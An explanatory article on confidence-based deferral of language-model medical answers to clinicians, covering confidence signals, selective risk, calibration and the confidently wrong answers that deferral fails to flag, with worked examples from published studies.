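# Confidently wrong medical answers that confidence-based deferral does not send to a clinician

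## How doubtful answers reach a clinician, and which errors stay behind

Large language models now pass written licensing exams for doctors, and developers want to use them to look up guidelines, triage patients and answer patients' questions. The models still get some answers wrong, but a clinician who checked every answer would save no time. A common proposal is therefore to have clinicians check only the doubtful ones. The system gives each answer a number, called the confidence signal, which should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. If the number falls below a set threshold, the system sends the question to a clinician. This step is called deferral, and machine-learning researchers call the general approach selective prediction.

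Deferral protects patients from a wrong answer only if the answer's confidence score is low enough to send it to a clinician. Confident errors, which are wrong answers with high scores, go out unreviewed.

### One question from start to finish

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Because language models pick their words partly at random, a model asked the same question several times may answer G12C on some runs and G12D, a different mutant, on others.

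Suppose that on this run the model writes G12D when the correct answer is G12C. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) divide the process into five steps: solve, score, select, intervene and release. They work on maths problems, but the steps are the same in medicine. The model has completed the first step with a wrong answer. The system then gives that answer a score of, say, 0.95. Because the score is above the threshold of 0.80, G12D becomes an accepted answer and reaches whoever asked without a clinician having seen it. Had the score been 0.60, the question would have gone to a clinician, who could have written G12C instead.

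*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, a 2024 comparison of such methods, describes two ways to choose the 0.80 threshold. The operator can set the highest error rate it will allow among accepted answers and accept as many answers as that limit permits. Or it can set the share of answers to accept and make the error rate among them as low as possible. A clinic with time for 200 reviews a day uses the second method. It reviews the 200 lowest-scoring answers, and the highest score among them sets the threshold.

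Some doubtful questions don't need a clinician right away, because one more fact about the patient might settle them. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) therefore lets a model decide, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician. The model chooses the action directly, with no threshold on a score. When three models received the same 200 sets of evidence from synthetic patients, they did not all choose the same action for 137 of them, so which questions a clinician sees can depend heavily on the model.

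### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence signal from a model is to ask for one, a method called verbalized confidence. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a multiple-choice exam question, then sent back the question and answer and asked for a rating from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain). This method works with any model that produces text. But the rating is itself generated text, and two models that are right equally often may use the scale differently.

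Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence without asking the model how sure it is. Before a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every candidate. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, and took the probability of that letter as the confidence signal. If the model answers "B" with a probability of 0.62, the signal is 0.62. Free text is harder to score this way because one fact can be worded in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the probability. The method also works only if the vendor exposes the probabilities, and Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because they couldn't access them.

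A third family of methods puts the same question to the model several times and checks whether the answers match. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, compares them by meaning. Two answers belong to one group if each implies the other, so "KRAS G12C" and "it targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" count as the same. The simpler version of the method takes the share p of answers in each group and computes −Σ p ln p. Entropy goes up with doubt, so a deferral system flips its sign. If seven of ten answers say G12C and three say G12D, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is zero, whether they all say G12C or all say G12D.

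A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's internal states, the numbers the network computes while producing the answer. To train one, a researcher collects answers already known to be right or wrong and records the internal state behind each. This requires access to the model's internals and a supply of labelled answers; Gulati and Wunder used thousands. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, compare four such probes with token-based and prompted signals on questions about medical images.

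These signals can disagree about the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that one model can have trustworthy token probabilities and untrustworthy verbalized confidence, or the reverse. If the model rates its confidence in the earlier wrong answer, G12D, at 95 out of 100, a system that relies on verbalized confidence releases the answer. A system that draws ten answers and defers when their entropy is above 0.5 finds the seven-to-three split and sends the same question to a clinician.

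### Counting what gets through

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The system sends the 200 answers with the lowest confidence scores to a clinician, and these include 70 of the 100 errors.

| | Confident: accepted | Doubtful: sent to a clinician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 770 | 130 | 900 |
| Wrong | 30 (unknown unknowns) | 70 (known unknowns) | 100 |
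| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The names in the "Wrong" row come from work on classifiers in general. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), following Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, calls a low-confidence error a known unknown and a high-confidence error an unknown unknown. The scheme also requires clinicians to spend time reviewing 130 right answers that they leave unchanged.

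Three figures sum up the table. Coverage is the share of all questions whose answers the system accepts, here 80%. Selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, here 30 out of 800, or 3.75%. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives the risk-coverage curve, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, treat as the full performance profile of a selective model. Error recall is the share of all wrong answers that deferral sends to a clinician, here 70%. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) calls this quantity risk reduction and calculates it as the number of errors released without deferral minus the number released with it, divided by the number released without deferral.

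A short count ties these figures together. Let N be the number of questions, p the overall error rate, b the share of questions under review and R the error recall. The model gets pN questions wrong. Deferral sends a fraction R of those to the clinician, which leaves p(1 − R)N errors among the accepted answers. There are (1 − b)N accepted answers. Divide, and N cancels:

selective risk = p(1 − R)/(1 − b)

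With p = 0.10, R = 0.70 and b = 0.20, this gives 0.03/0.80, or 3.75% again. Gulati and Wunder prove the identity with the same count. The identity holds for any model and any signal.

- Random review achieves nothing for the accepted answers. If the clinician looked at 200 answers picked by lot, about 20 errors would be among them, and 80 would remain among 800. That is 10%, the rate with no review at all. The signal helps only to the extent that R exceeds b.
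- The review budget sets a ceiling. Fifty reviews can catch at most 50 of the 100 errors, so even a flawless signal would leave 50 wrong answers among 950, or 5.3%.
- The same recall can go with very different risks. Give the model harder questions, so that it gets 200 wrong, and keep R and b as they were: selective risk doubles to 7.5%.

The identity counts the errors that reach the clinician but doesn't measure how many the clinician corrects. It also requires an answer key. An exam benchmark has one, but a clinic has none for the answers it accepts, so the clinic can't tell the 30 errors from the 770 correct answers.

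### Ranking and calibration

Papers on confidence signals often report neither selective risk nor error recall. They report discrimination and calibration, which answer different questions.

Discrimination is how well the confidence signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

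AUROC summarises the whole ranking, though, while a clinic works at one review budget. Gulati and Wunder show that error recall, averaged over every budget from 0% to 100%, equals p/2 + (1 − p) × AUROC, where p is the share of answers that are wrong. Recall at an 80% budget, which no clinic would choose, therefore counts as much as recall at 5%. On one of their maths datasets, two signals had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87, too close to tell apart. With 5% of answers under review, the signal with the lower AUROC caught 40% of the errors and the other caught 31%.

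Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are correct. Among answers with confidence 0.9, nine in ten should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help choose which answers to review. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but every answer has the same score, so the scores give no basis for sending one answer to a clinician rather than another. Real methods can come close to this. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), on general question answering, reports a training method that kept a low ECE when there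 were few labelled examples but ranked answers less well than a competing method, probably because its confidence stayed close to average accuracy.

Confident errors remain even when the confidence signal is calibrated and ranks answers well. Suppose a model again answers 1,000 questions. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 800 answers, of which 760 (95%) are right, and 0.70 to the other 200, of which 140 (70%) are right, so ECE is zero. If the threshold is 0.90, the system accepts the 800 answers, and 40 of them are wrong. That is the one-in-twenty error rate that a confidence of 0.95 implies. The clinic can use calibration to estimate how many errors to expect at that confidence level, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

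### "Confident" by which signal, above which threshold

In that last example, the number of confident errors depends on the threshold. At 0.90 there are 40. At 0.65 the system accepts every answer, so all 100 errors are confident. At 0.97 it accepts no answers, so there are no confident errors. Published thresholds also vary. In its main experiments on biomedical questions, *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) counts a wrong answer as confident above 0.7, and it then tries other values. Raising the threshold removes confident errors but withholds more correct answers, and Boie and colleagues accept that no single threshold suits every use.

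The signal matters just as much. Bentegeac and colleagues scored the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, with two signals, and the best threshold was 98% for both. Of the model's wrong answers, 91% passed that threshold on verbalized confidence and 37% on token probability. So the claim that a model makes many confident errors has no definite meaning without a stated signal and threshold. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses agreement among eight sampled answers as the signal and unanimity as the threshold.

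The error rate also depends on the denominator. The 30 accepted errors in the table are 30% of all errors, 3.75% of accepted answers and 3% of all questions. Yang and Wu's wrong decision rate is a share of all questions, while Bentegeac and colleagues' 91% is a share of errors. Comparing such figures without converting them to the same denominator would be badly misleading.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure how often a model is confidently wrong, because it counts gaps between confidence and accuracy in either direction. Boie and colleagues write that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions, but this does not follow, and they name no confidence threshold. A model that assigns 0.80 confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, yet a threshold of 0.85 would send all its answers to a clinician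 and release no errors. If the model instead assigned 0.90 to every answer with the same accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but the same threshold would release every answer, and a tenth of them would be wrong.

### Three views of the gap

There are at least three views of how serious a gap deferral leaves. The first treats it mainly as a measurement problem. On this view, most wrong answers come with some detectable uncertainty, but verbalized confidence is a poor measure of it, and a better signal with a sensible threshold will send most errors to a clinician. Bentegeac and colleagues make a case of this kind for token probability. The second view is that some errors come with no detectable uncertainty. Wang and colleagues start from the case of a model that learned a falsehood in training and may repeat it on every draw, and Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help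 when a model is consistently wrong. The third view is that counting the model's confident errors is the wrong measure, because the model and the clinician together determine what reaches the patient. The clinician may let a flagged error through because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or may spot a released error that no signal caught. The disagreement depends on facts that researchers can at least try to measure: how common confident errors are in current models, whether better signals catch them, how much harm they do, and whether anyone can find them after release.

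## The case that most wrong answers can be flagged

Supporters of confidence-based deferral say that language models make most of their mistakes on questions where they spread probability over several answers. If so, most wrong answers have low confidence, and a clinic that reviews low-confidence answers would catch most of the errors. Some confident errors would remain, but a stricter threshold would leave fewer.

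### From the reject option to medical imaging

Confidence-based deferral is older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. The system rejects the input if the probability of the most probable class is below a threshold.

The threshold follows from two costs. Suppose a released error costs e, a review costs r, and the clinician corrects every error under review. If an answer has probability w of being right, releasing it costs (1 − w)e on average and reviewing it costs r. Releasing is cheaper when

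w > 1 − r/e

If the harm from one wrong answer equals the cost of 20 clinician reviews, answers with confidence below 0.95 go to a clinician. No other way of choosing the same number of answers for review would leave fewer errors among the unreviewed answers.

This holds only if w is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Supporters of deferral therefore have to show that the confidence signal is good enough, which no theorem can do for them.

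The costing above also assumes that the clinician is always right. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, dropped that assumption when they built CoDoC, a deferral system for medical images. CoDoC is added to an existing image classifier without changing it. To train it, a hospital supplies three facts about each past case: the classifier's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease); the clinician's reading; and the true diagnosis, for instance from a biopsy. CoDoC uses these to estimate how the classifier and the clinician compare at each score. It smooths the estimates, because a hospital may have only a few dozen cancers to learn from, and defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. These are the middle scores, according to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) in *Developing reliable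 AI tools for healthcare*. At very low and very high scores, CoDoC accepts the classifier's diagnosis.

One test used screening mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers interpret each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The readers found 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the women without cancer. The classifier alone did worse, at 64.9% and 93.9%. With CoDoC deferring some cases to the readers, the combination found 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, and readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false alarms, though the reduction calculated from the clearance rates in their results table is about 20%.

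CoDoC also helped when a breast cancer classifier lost accuracy on a US population that was not in its training data. After being tuned on local cases, CoDoC deferred more of the cases where the classifier was unreliable. It did better than either the classifier or the clinicians alone, and required fewer than one clinician reading for every two women.

Results for tuberculosis were mixed. Five commercial classifiers read chest X-rays from Dhaka to decide who needed a sputum test, and CoDoC improved three of them. For the two most accurate, Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether any rule based on the score could have helped. They allowed up to ten separate score ranges for deferral and trained the rule on the test cases themselves, which should have made it look better than it was. It still gained almost nothing. Deferring a case helps only if the person who receives it is more likely to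 get it right. Both classifiers were already markedly better than the radiologists, and no range of scores picked out enough cases where a radiologist would have done better.

These results come from image classifiers, which produce one score per case. For medical question answering, supporters need a language model signal that works about as well.

### Nine models on a licensing exam

Much of their evidence comes from Bentegeac and colleagues, who gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam in mid-2024. The researchers used a single prompt to ask each model for a letter choice and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, so they could compare verbalized confidence and token probability on the same answers.

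The models rated their confidence in multiples of five and almost always above 80. The typical rating was 90 for Llama 3.1-70b and 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaves little room to tell right answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities were also high but varied more. Models often put nearly all the probability on one answer letter when they were right and spread it across several when they were wrong. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that a model divides its probability among the options when it lacks the relevant knowledge. That would explain why errors are concentrated at low token probabilities.

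For each model and signal, they then chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

| Model | AUROC, verbalized confidence | AUROC, token probability | Verbalized confidence: right / wrong answers accepted | Token probability: right / wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 95% / 91% | 66% / 37% |
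| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 70% / 51% | 71% / 17% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 66% / 26% | 79% / 13% |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 | 76% / 63% | 64% / 29% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 90% / 72% | 66% / 9.6% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 55% / 52% | 44% / 12% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 80% / 68% | 67% / 27% |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 | 40% / 24% | 62% / 26% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 17% / 9.5% | 60% / 19% |

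The AUROC values here come from the study's results table. The abstract lists slightly different values, with a range of 0.52 to 0.68 for verbalized confidence and a minimum of 0.71 for token probability. Token probability ranks answers better than verbalized confidence for every model in both sets of values.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's verbalized confidence is close to useless, since a system that relies on it accepts nearly every answer, right or wrong. A system that relies on Gemma 2-27b's accepts only 9.5% of wrong answers but also only 17% of right ones, so a clinician would have to review more than four-fifths of the exam.

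The strongest evidence for deferral comes from GPT-4o, which answered 89% of the questions correctly and so got 110 wrong in every 1,000. At its best threshold on token probability, the system accepts about 717 of every 1,000 answers, of which 14 are wrong. The clinician reviews the other 283 and finds 96 errors, compared with about 31 if those 283 had been chosen at random. Selective risk falls from 11% with no deferral to 2%, and error recall is 87%. The remaining 13% of errors are released without review. The confidence interval for that share is 8.8% to 17%, so the number of released errors could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 19 per 1,000 questions.

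With the same model but verbalized confidence, the system accepts about 616 answers, 29 of them wrong, and the clinician reviews the other 384. Switching to token probability would halve the number of wrong answers it accepts and reduce the clinician's reviews by about 100, without changing the model's answers.

A better confidence signal can't make up for a weak model, though. GPT-3.5 Turbo gets about 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. Token probability flags 63% of those errors, but about 148 are still accepted, and they make up more than a quarter of all accepted answers.

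The Youden index also implicitly weighs errors against reviews, because it treats one percentage point of right answers as equal to one percentage point of wrong answers. For GPT-4o, a point of right answers is about nine answers and a point of wrong answers is about one, so the chosen threshold treats releasing one more error as an even trade for avoiding roughly nine reviews. By Chow's reasoning, this threshold is correct if a wrong answer is about as bad as nine reviews. A hospital that considers a wrong diagnosis far worse than that should set a stricter threshold and accept a longer review queue. It isn't clear how much stricter the threshold could be, because GPT-4o's threshold on token probability already rounds to 100%.

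The figures also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they used to measure its performance. The bias is probably small with a single threshold and this many questions. A bigger risk for a clinic is that new questions will differ from the ones it used to set the threshold. On a licensing exam from mainland China, token probability's AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b, which is little better than chance. The researchers suspect that these small models saw too little Chinese text in training.

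On the US exam, the result held for both basic science and clinical questions, and changing the prompt made little difference for most models. A measure of how the probability was spread over all the answer letters did about as well as the probability of the chosen letter alone.

Across the nine models, the more accurate ones also had more informative signals. Supporters can argue that better models would therefore make fewer errors and flag a larger share of them. But all nine date from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern may not hold for models trained differently. Some evidence on newer models comes from Boie and colleagues, who found that verbalized confidence was better calibrated in larger models within OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

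### Agreement among repeated answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but clinicians and patients mostly ask open questions, where token probability is harder to use. For these, supporters of confidence-based deferral can instead measure how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

Agreement between repeated answers distinguishes right answers from wrong ones reasonably well on open-ended patient cases. With GPT-4, 15 attempts per question gave an AUROC of 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for choice of treatment. The treatment figure may be lower because several treatments can be partly right when only one is best, so a model may alternate between acceptable options or repeatedly choose one that is not the best.

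The system also has to decide when two free-text answers agree. It can ask another language model to count the matching answers, or it can turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how close the embeddings are. Closeness scores can rank answers well, but they bunch near the top of the scale, so a clinic would need past cases with known answers to learn what a score of 0.9 means.

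Bentegeac and colleagues consider repeated questioning too slow and expensive for clinical use, whereas token probability is available with the first answer. A hospital might still pay for 15 attempts on a difficult diagnosis, but perhaps not on every routine question.

Results from test questions also may not carry over to patients. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that agreement can stand in for uncertainty, but points out that the evidence came from question answering, which differs from work with real electronic health records.

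Later models are still overconfident. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* applied agreement-based measures to o1, Gemini-pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models' repeated answers agreed more often than their low accuracy warranted, and smaller models were worse. Deferral can still work with an overconfident model, because a clinic can raise its confidence threshold. But a clinic that read 90% agreement as a 90% chance of being right would release far more errors than it expected.

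### Deferral with reasons attached

Deferral also depends on what the clinician does with a flagged case, and most systems hand it over without guidance. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that provides some. A language model reads a radiology report, estimates the probability that a disorder is present, and gives its main reasons for and against, one of each. If the probability is close to 0.5, the system sends the case to a person along with those reasons.

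The test used 100 reports of MRI scans of the lower spine. For each report, the model judged whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at each of six levels of the spine, for a total of 1,800 yes-or-no judgements. This is easier than medical question answering because the evidence is in the report. But the test allows a comparison between two signals from the same model, the probability it states in words and the output of a probe that reads its internal state.

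Strong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on the cases it kept, averaged over every possible deferral rate. Before any extra training, the smaller of their two models scored 0.897 with the stated probability and 0.995 with the probe. After training on examples from the larger model, the scores were 0.988 and 0.997. A program that always answered "absent" would be right about 95% of the time. Before the extra training, the stated probability scored below that baseline and the probe scored clearly above it. As on the licensing exam, a signal from inside the model was more useful than the probability it stated.

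Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, then judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain. Each participant answered first, saw the model's guidance only if the model disagreed, and could then change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average the guided participants were more accurate than the model. How often they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

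To supporters, the pilot suggests that flagged errors can be corrected as well as found. But it was small, and its participants were not the clinicians who would do this work in a hospital. Participants also had to answer before seeing the model's answer, which may have kept them from following it too readily, and a busy clinic might skip that step.

### What supporters concede

Bentegeac and colleagues limit their claim to single-choice questions because methods for combining the probabilities of many tokens into one score are still under development. They expect more difficulty with reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer, because the probability of the final letter reflects only the last step. If a hospital's vendor doesn't expose token probabilities, the hospital must use verbalized confidence or pay for repeated answers.

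The imaging results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the CoDoC research purely theoretical, and no deferral decision in it changed a patient's treatment. Dvijotham and colleagues also assumed that the clinician reads each image without seeing the classifier's output. They acknowledge that many clinicians use such tools as assistants, and that the output can bias them without their noticing.

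Strong and colleagues likewise worry that their guidance may anchor clinicians to the model's view or reinforce clinicians' existing beliefs. They add that clinicians need to know what data the model was trained on, because its performance may change when patients or reports no longer resemble those data.

Even the best result leaves some errors unflagged. In the GPT-4o example, 14 wrong answers and 703 right answers are not flagged, and all of them have token probabilities that round to 100%.

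## The case that some errors carry no sign of doubt

Supporters of deferral think it works well and that refining it would reduce the errors it still misses. Critics think many of these errors occur because the model has learned a false fact, rather than merely lacking the true one. Such a model may put nearly all its probability on the false answer, leaving no spread across answers for a confidence signal to detect.

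### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Before language models became common, researchers were already looking for ways to find confident errors. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied a classifier meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain any. If the classifier is right about 95% of pages of each kind, someone checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. The usual shortcut is to check the pages on which the classifier is least certain. This finds "known unknowns", where the classifier's confidence is low, and steers the checker away from "unknown unknowns", where its confidence is high but its answer is wrong.

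The researchers paid members of the public to submit pages that the classifier would mislabel. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each one the classifier got wrong, with trusted judges deciding what the page really contained. In early versions of the game, players had to wait up to a few hours for a verdict. When the researchers added instant feedback, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier labeled hateful, because those were easier to find. The final version had a separate task for each kind of mistake and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

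For comparison, student interns checked pages drawn evenly from across the confidence range and found errors in 9% of them, while 27% of the players' submissions were errors. For a second classifier, which looked for adult content, the figures were 16% for the interns and just over 25% for the players. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the interns' sample were near misses.

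These percentages don't measure how common confident errors are, since the players were hunting for them. The more useful finding is that the errors had a pattern. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier only on errors the players found, and it sorted other errors they found fairly accurately, which would be hard if the errors were unrelated. It did poorly on errors from the comparison sample, and a classifier trained on that sample did poorly on the players' errors. The original classifier seems to have been confidently wrong about whole kinds of page.

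### Searching for blind spots by resemblance

Lakkaraju and colleagues built an automatic search on the same idea. In their example, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two groups, so the classifier may learn only colour. It will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence, and the confidence score won't reveal the mistake. But white dogs look alike, so finding one mislabelled dog helps the search find others.

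The search takes all the photographs that the classifier has confidently labelled "cat" and groups them by appearance and confidence score. A person who knows the true labels then checks a fixed number of them, starting with one from each group. After that, the search favours groups that have produced errors but occasionally tries groups it has barely explored. As the errors in one group run out, it moves to another.

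In a test on cat and dog photographs, the search could check a fifth of the cases above a confidence threshold of 0.65. It returned often to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and less often to white cats, which were included. It did better than checking cases at random or checking the least confident cases above the threshold, the second of which is roughly what a clinic would do by raising its threshold slightly.

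The method assumes that confident errors occur in clusters and that the available features distinguish those clusters from correct cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that without the second assumption, no algorithm could beat a blind search. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* later combined the human and automatic methods, using readable rules that approximate how a classifier makes its confident predictions.

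These studies tested classifiers for text and images, so they apply to medical question answering only by analogy. But in each study, the researchers had to get the correct label from a person because they could not infer it from the classifier's confidence.

### A falsehood repeated every time

Semantic entropy is zero when all of a language model's sampled answers agree, even if they are wrong. Suppose a model asked for the target of sotorasib gives the wrong answer, G12D, with probability q on each attempt. The chance that ten attempts all give G12D is q¹⁰, which is about 3% if q is 0.7, 60% if q is 0.95 and 90% if q is 0.99.

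Suppose the model gives the right answer to a second question with the same probability q and spreads the remaining probability in the same way. Its repeated answers will show the same pattern of agreement, so no threshold on semantic entropy can separate the two questions. Asking 1,000 times instead of ten would estimate q more precisely, but q is the same for both questions. Token probability has the same limitation, because for a single-letter answer it is q.

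Farquhar and colleagues, who invented semantic entropy, accept that some errors carry no sign of doubt. They designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and errors that it learned from false training data, such as common misconceptions. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), Farquhar says that the most dangerous AI failures are confident and systematic.

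*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for clinicians, describes answers with low semantic entropy as more trustworthy and the method as ready to serve as a safety gate in clinical workflows. When a model's repeated answers agree, they are more likely to be right on average, but the gate would also let through any false answer that the model gives every time.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are a principal category of error, based on a comparison of two detection methods. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, they tested semantic entropy against all wrong answers, including the kinds it isn't designed to catch, and its average AUROC was 0.79. A probe of the model's internal state, which can detect other kinds of error too, reached only 0.69. This is only weak evidence for their conclusion, because a probe may do badly for other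 reasons, such as unsuitable training examples. The models tested also date from 2023.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, examined questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. They tested two models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on two sets of general-knowledge questions, one in Chinese and one in English. They report that in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong.

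That figure is the worst case. The precision results in their table imply that about 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong on the Chinese questions and 25% on the English ones, compared with about 23% and 14% for ERNIE. Even 14% would be high for a clinic that releases answers because they are unanimous, but these are fairly small models answering trivia, and the rate for medical answers needs to be measured separately.

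### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it normally gets right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors.

They first established what each model knew. They put general-knowledge questions to it six times and kept those that it consistently answered correctly.

Next they asked the model the same questions with a different lead-in. In one version, the user writes like a child who wants help with a big school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that they only need to pass, and includes deliberate spelling mistakes. Neither lead-in changes the meaning of the questions. They kept the cases in which the model now gave a wrong answer, and threw out any that might have been correct but worded differently.

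Finally, they measured the model's certainty in these wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to choose the threshold that minimized the total of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Right answers are far more common in practice, and using the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold, leaving more wrong answers above it.

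Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still exceeded the threshold. The same confident errors also appeared under both lead-ins more often than chance would explain. Simhi and colleagues compared this overlap with the overlap between random sets of errors of the same size. For a Llama model on one question set, 27% of the confident errors appeared under both lead-ins, against about 4% for the random sets.

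"Confident" is a loose term here, though, because the best threshold on token probability for the basic version of the Mistral model was only 0.5. About 20% of that version's errors were above it, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.95 would send many of those to a clinician. The version of Mistral with extra training to follow instructions is more worrying, because it is closer to the products people use and about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Size didn't help much either, as a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was about as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

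The 10–40% range comes from general-knowledge questions put to small open models, with lead-ins designed to cause errors, so it does not measure the share of all errors that are confident, in medicine or elsewhere. Simhi and colleagues also deliberately left out errors that come from a false belief, where the model's settled answer is wrong. Including those would probably raise the share of confident errors, and including questions for which the model lacks the answer would probably lower it.

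So the experiment leaves out the repeated falsehood that is central to the critics' case, and shows another way to be confidently wrong. It may still be relevant to medicine, because patients rarely phrase their questions as an exam does. A model that passes an exam could get the same fact wrong, with no less certainty, when a worried parent asks about it.

### How a medical answer goes confidently wrong

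Training text can contain medical mistakes, or guidance that has since gone out of date. Suppose doctors prescribed a drug as the first choice for 20 years, and a guideline then advised against it. Most of the training text about the drug would still recommend it. The model may therefore recommend it on every attempt, with a high token probability that reflects how often the advice appears in that text. The answer would also match the answer key of a test set written before the guideline changed. Farquhar and colleagues name false training data as a cause of consistent errors, which makes it a plausible source of confident medical errors, but they don't measure how many errors it explains.

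There is better medical evidence for a second route, in which a familiar pattern overrides an unusual detail. In people, psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, where a habitual solution blocks a better one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested for it with 100 new multiple-choice questions. Answering them correctly required only knowledge that a new medical graduate should have, and the team kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for such a graduate.

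One question concerns a patient who has no brain and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. Medical texts often link these drugs with bleeding in the brain, and one answer choice reflects that link, although such a bleed is impossible in this patient. In a question about such a patient, GPT-4o reasoned that an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, could be a sign of bleeding, but anyone without a brain would have an abnormal EEG. The right choice was to find out more about the patient's history before treating anything, because the question didn't say whether the patient's lethargy was new.

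In another question, OpenAI's o1 model had to respond to an untrustworthy blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. The model chose to recheck the reading, which is usually sensible when a reading is doubtful, but it proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff that doesn't exist.

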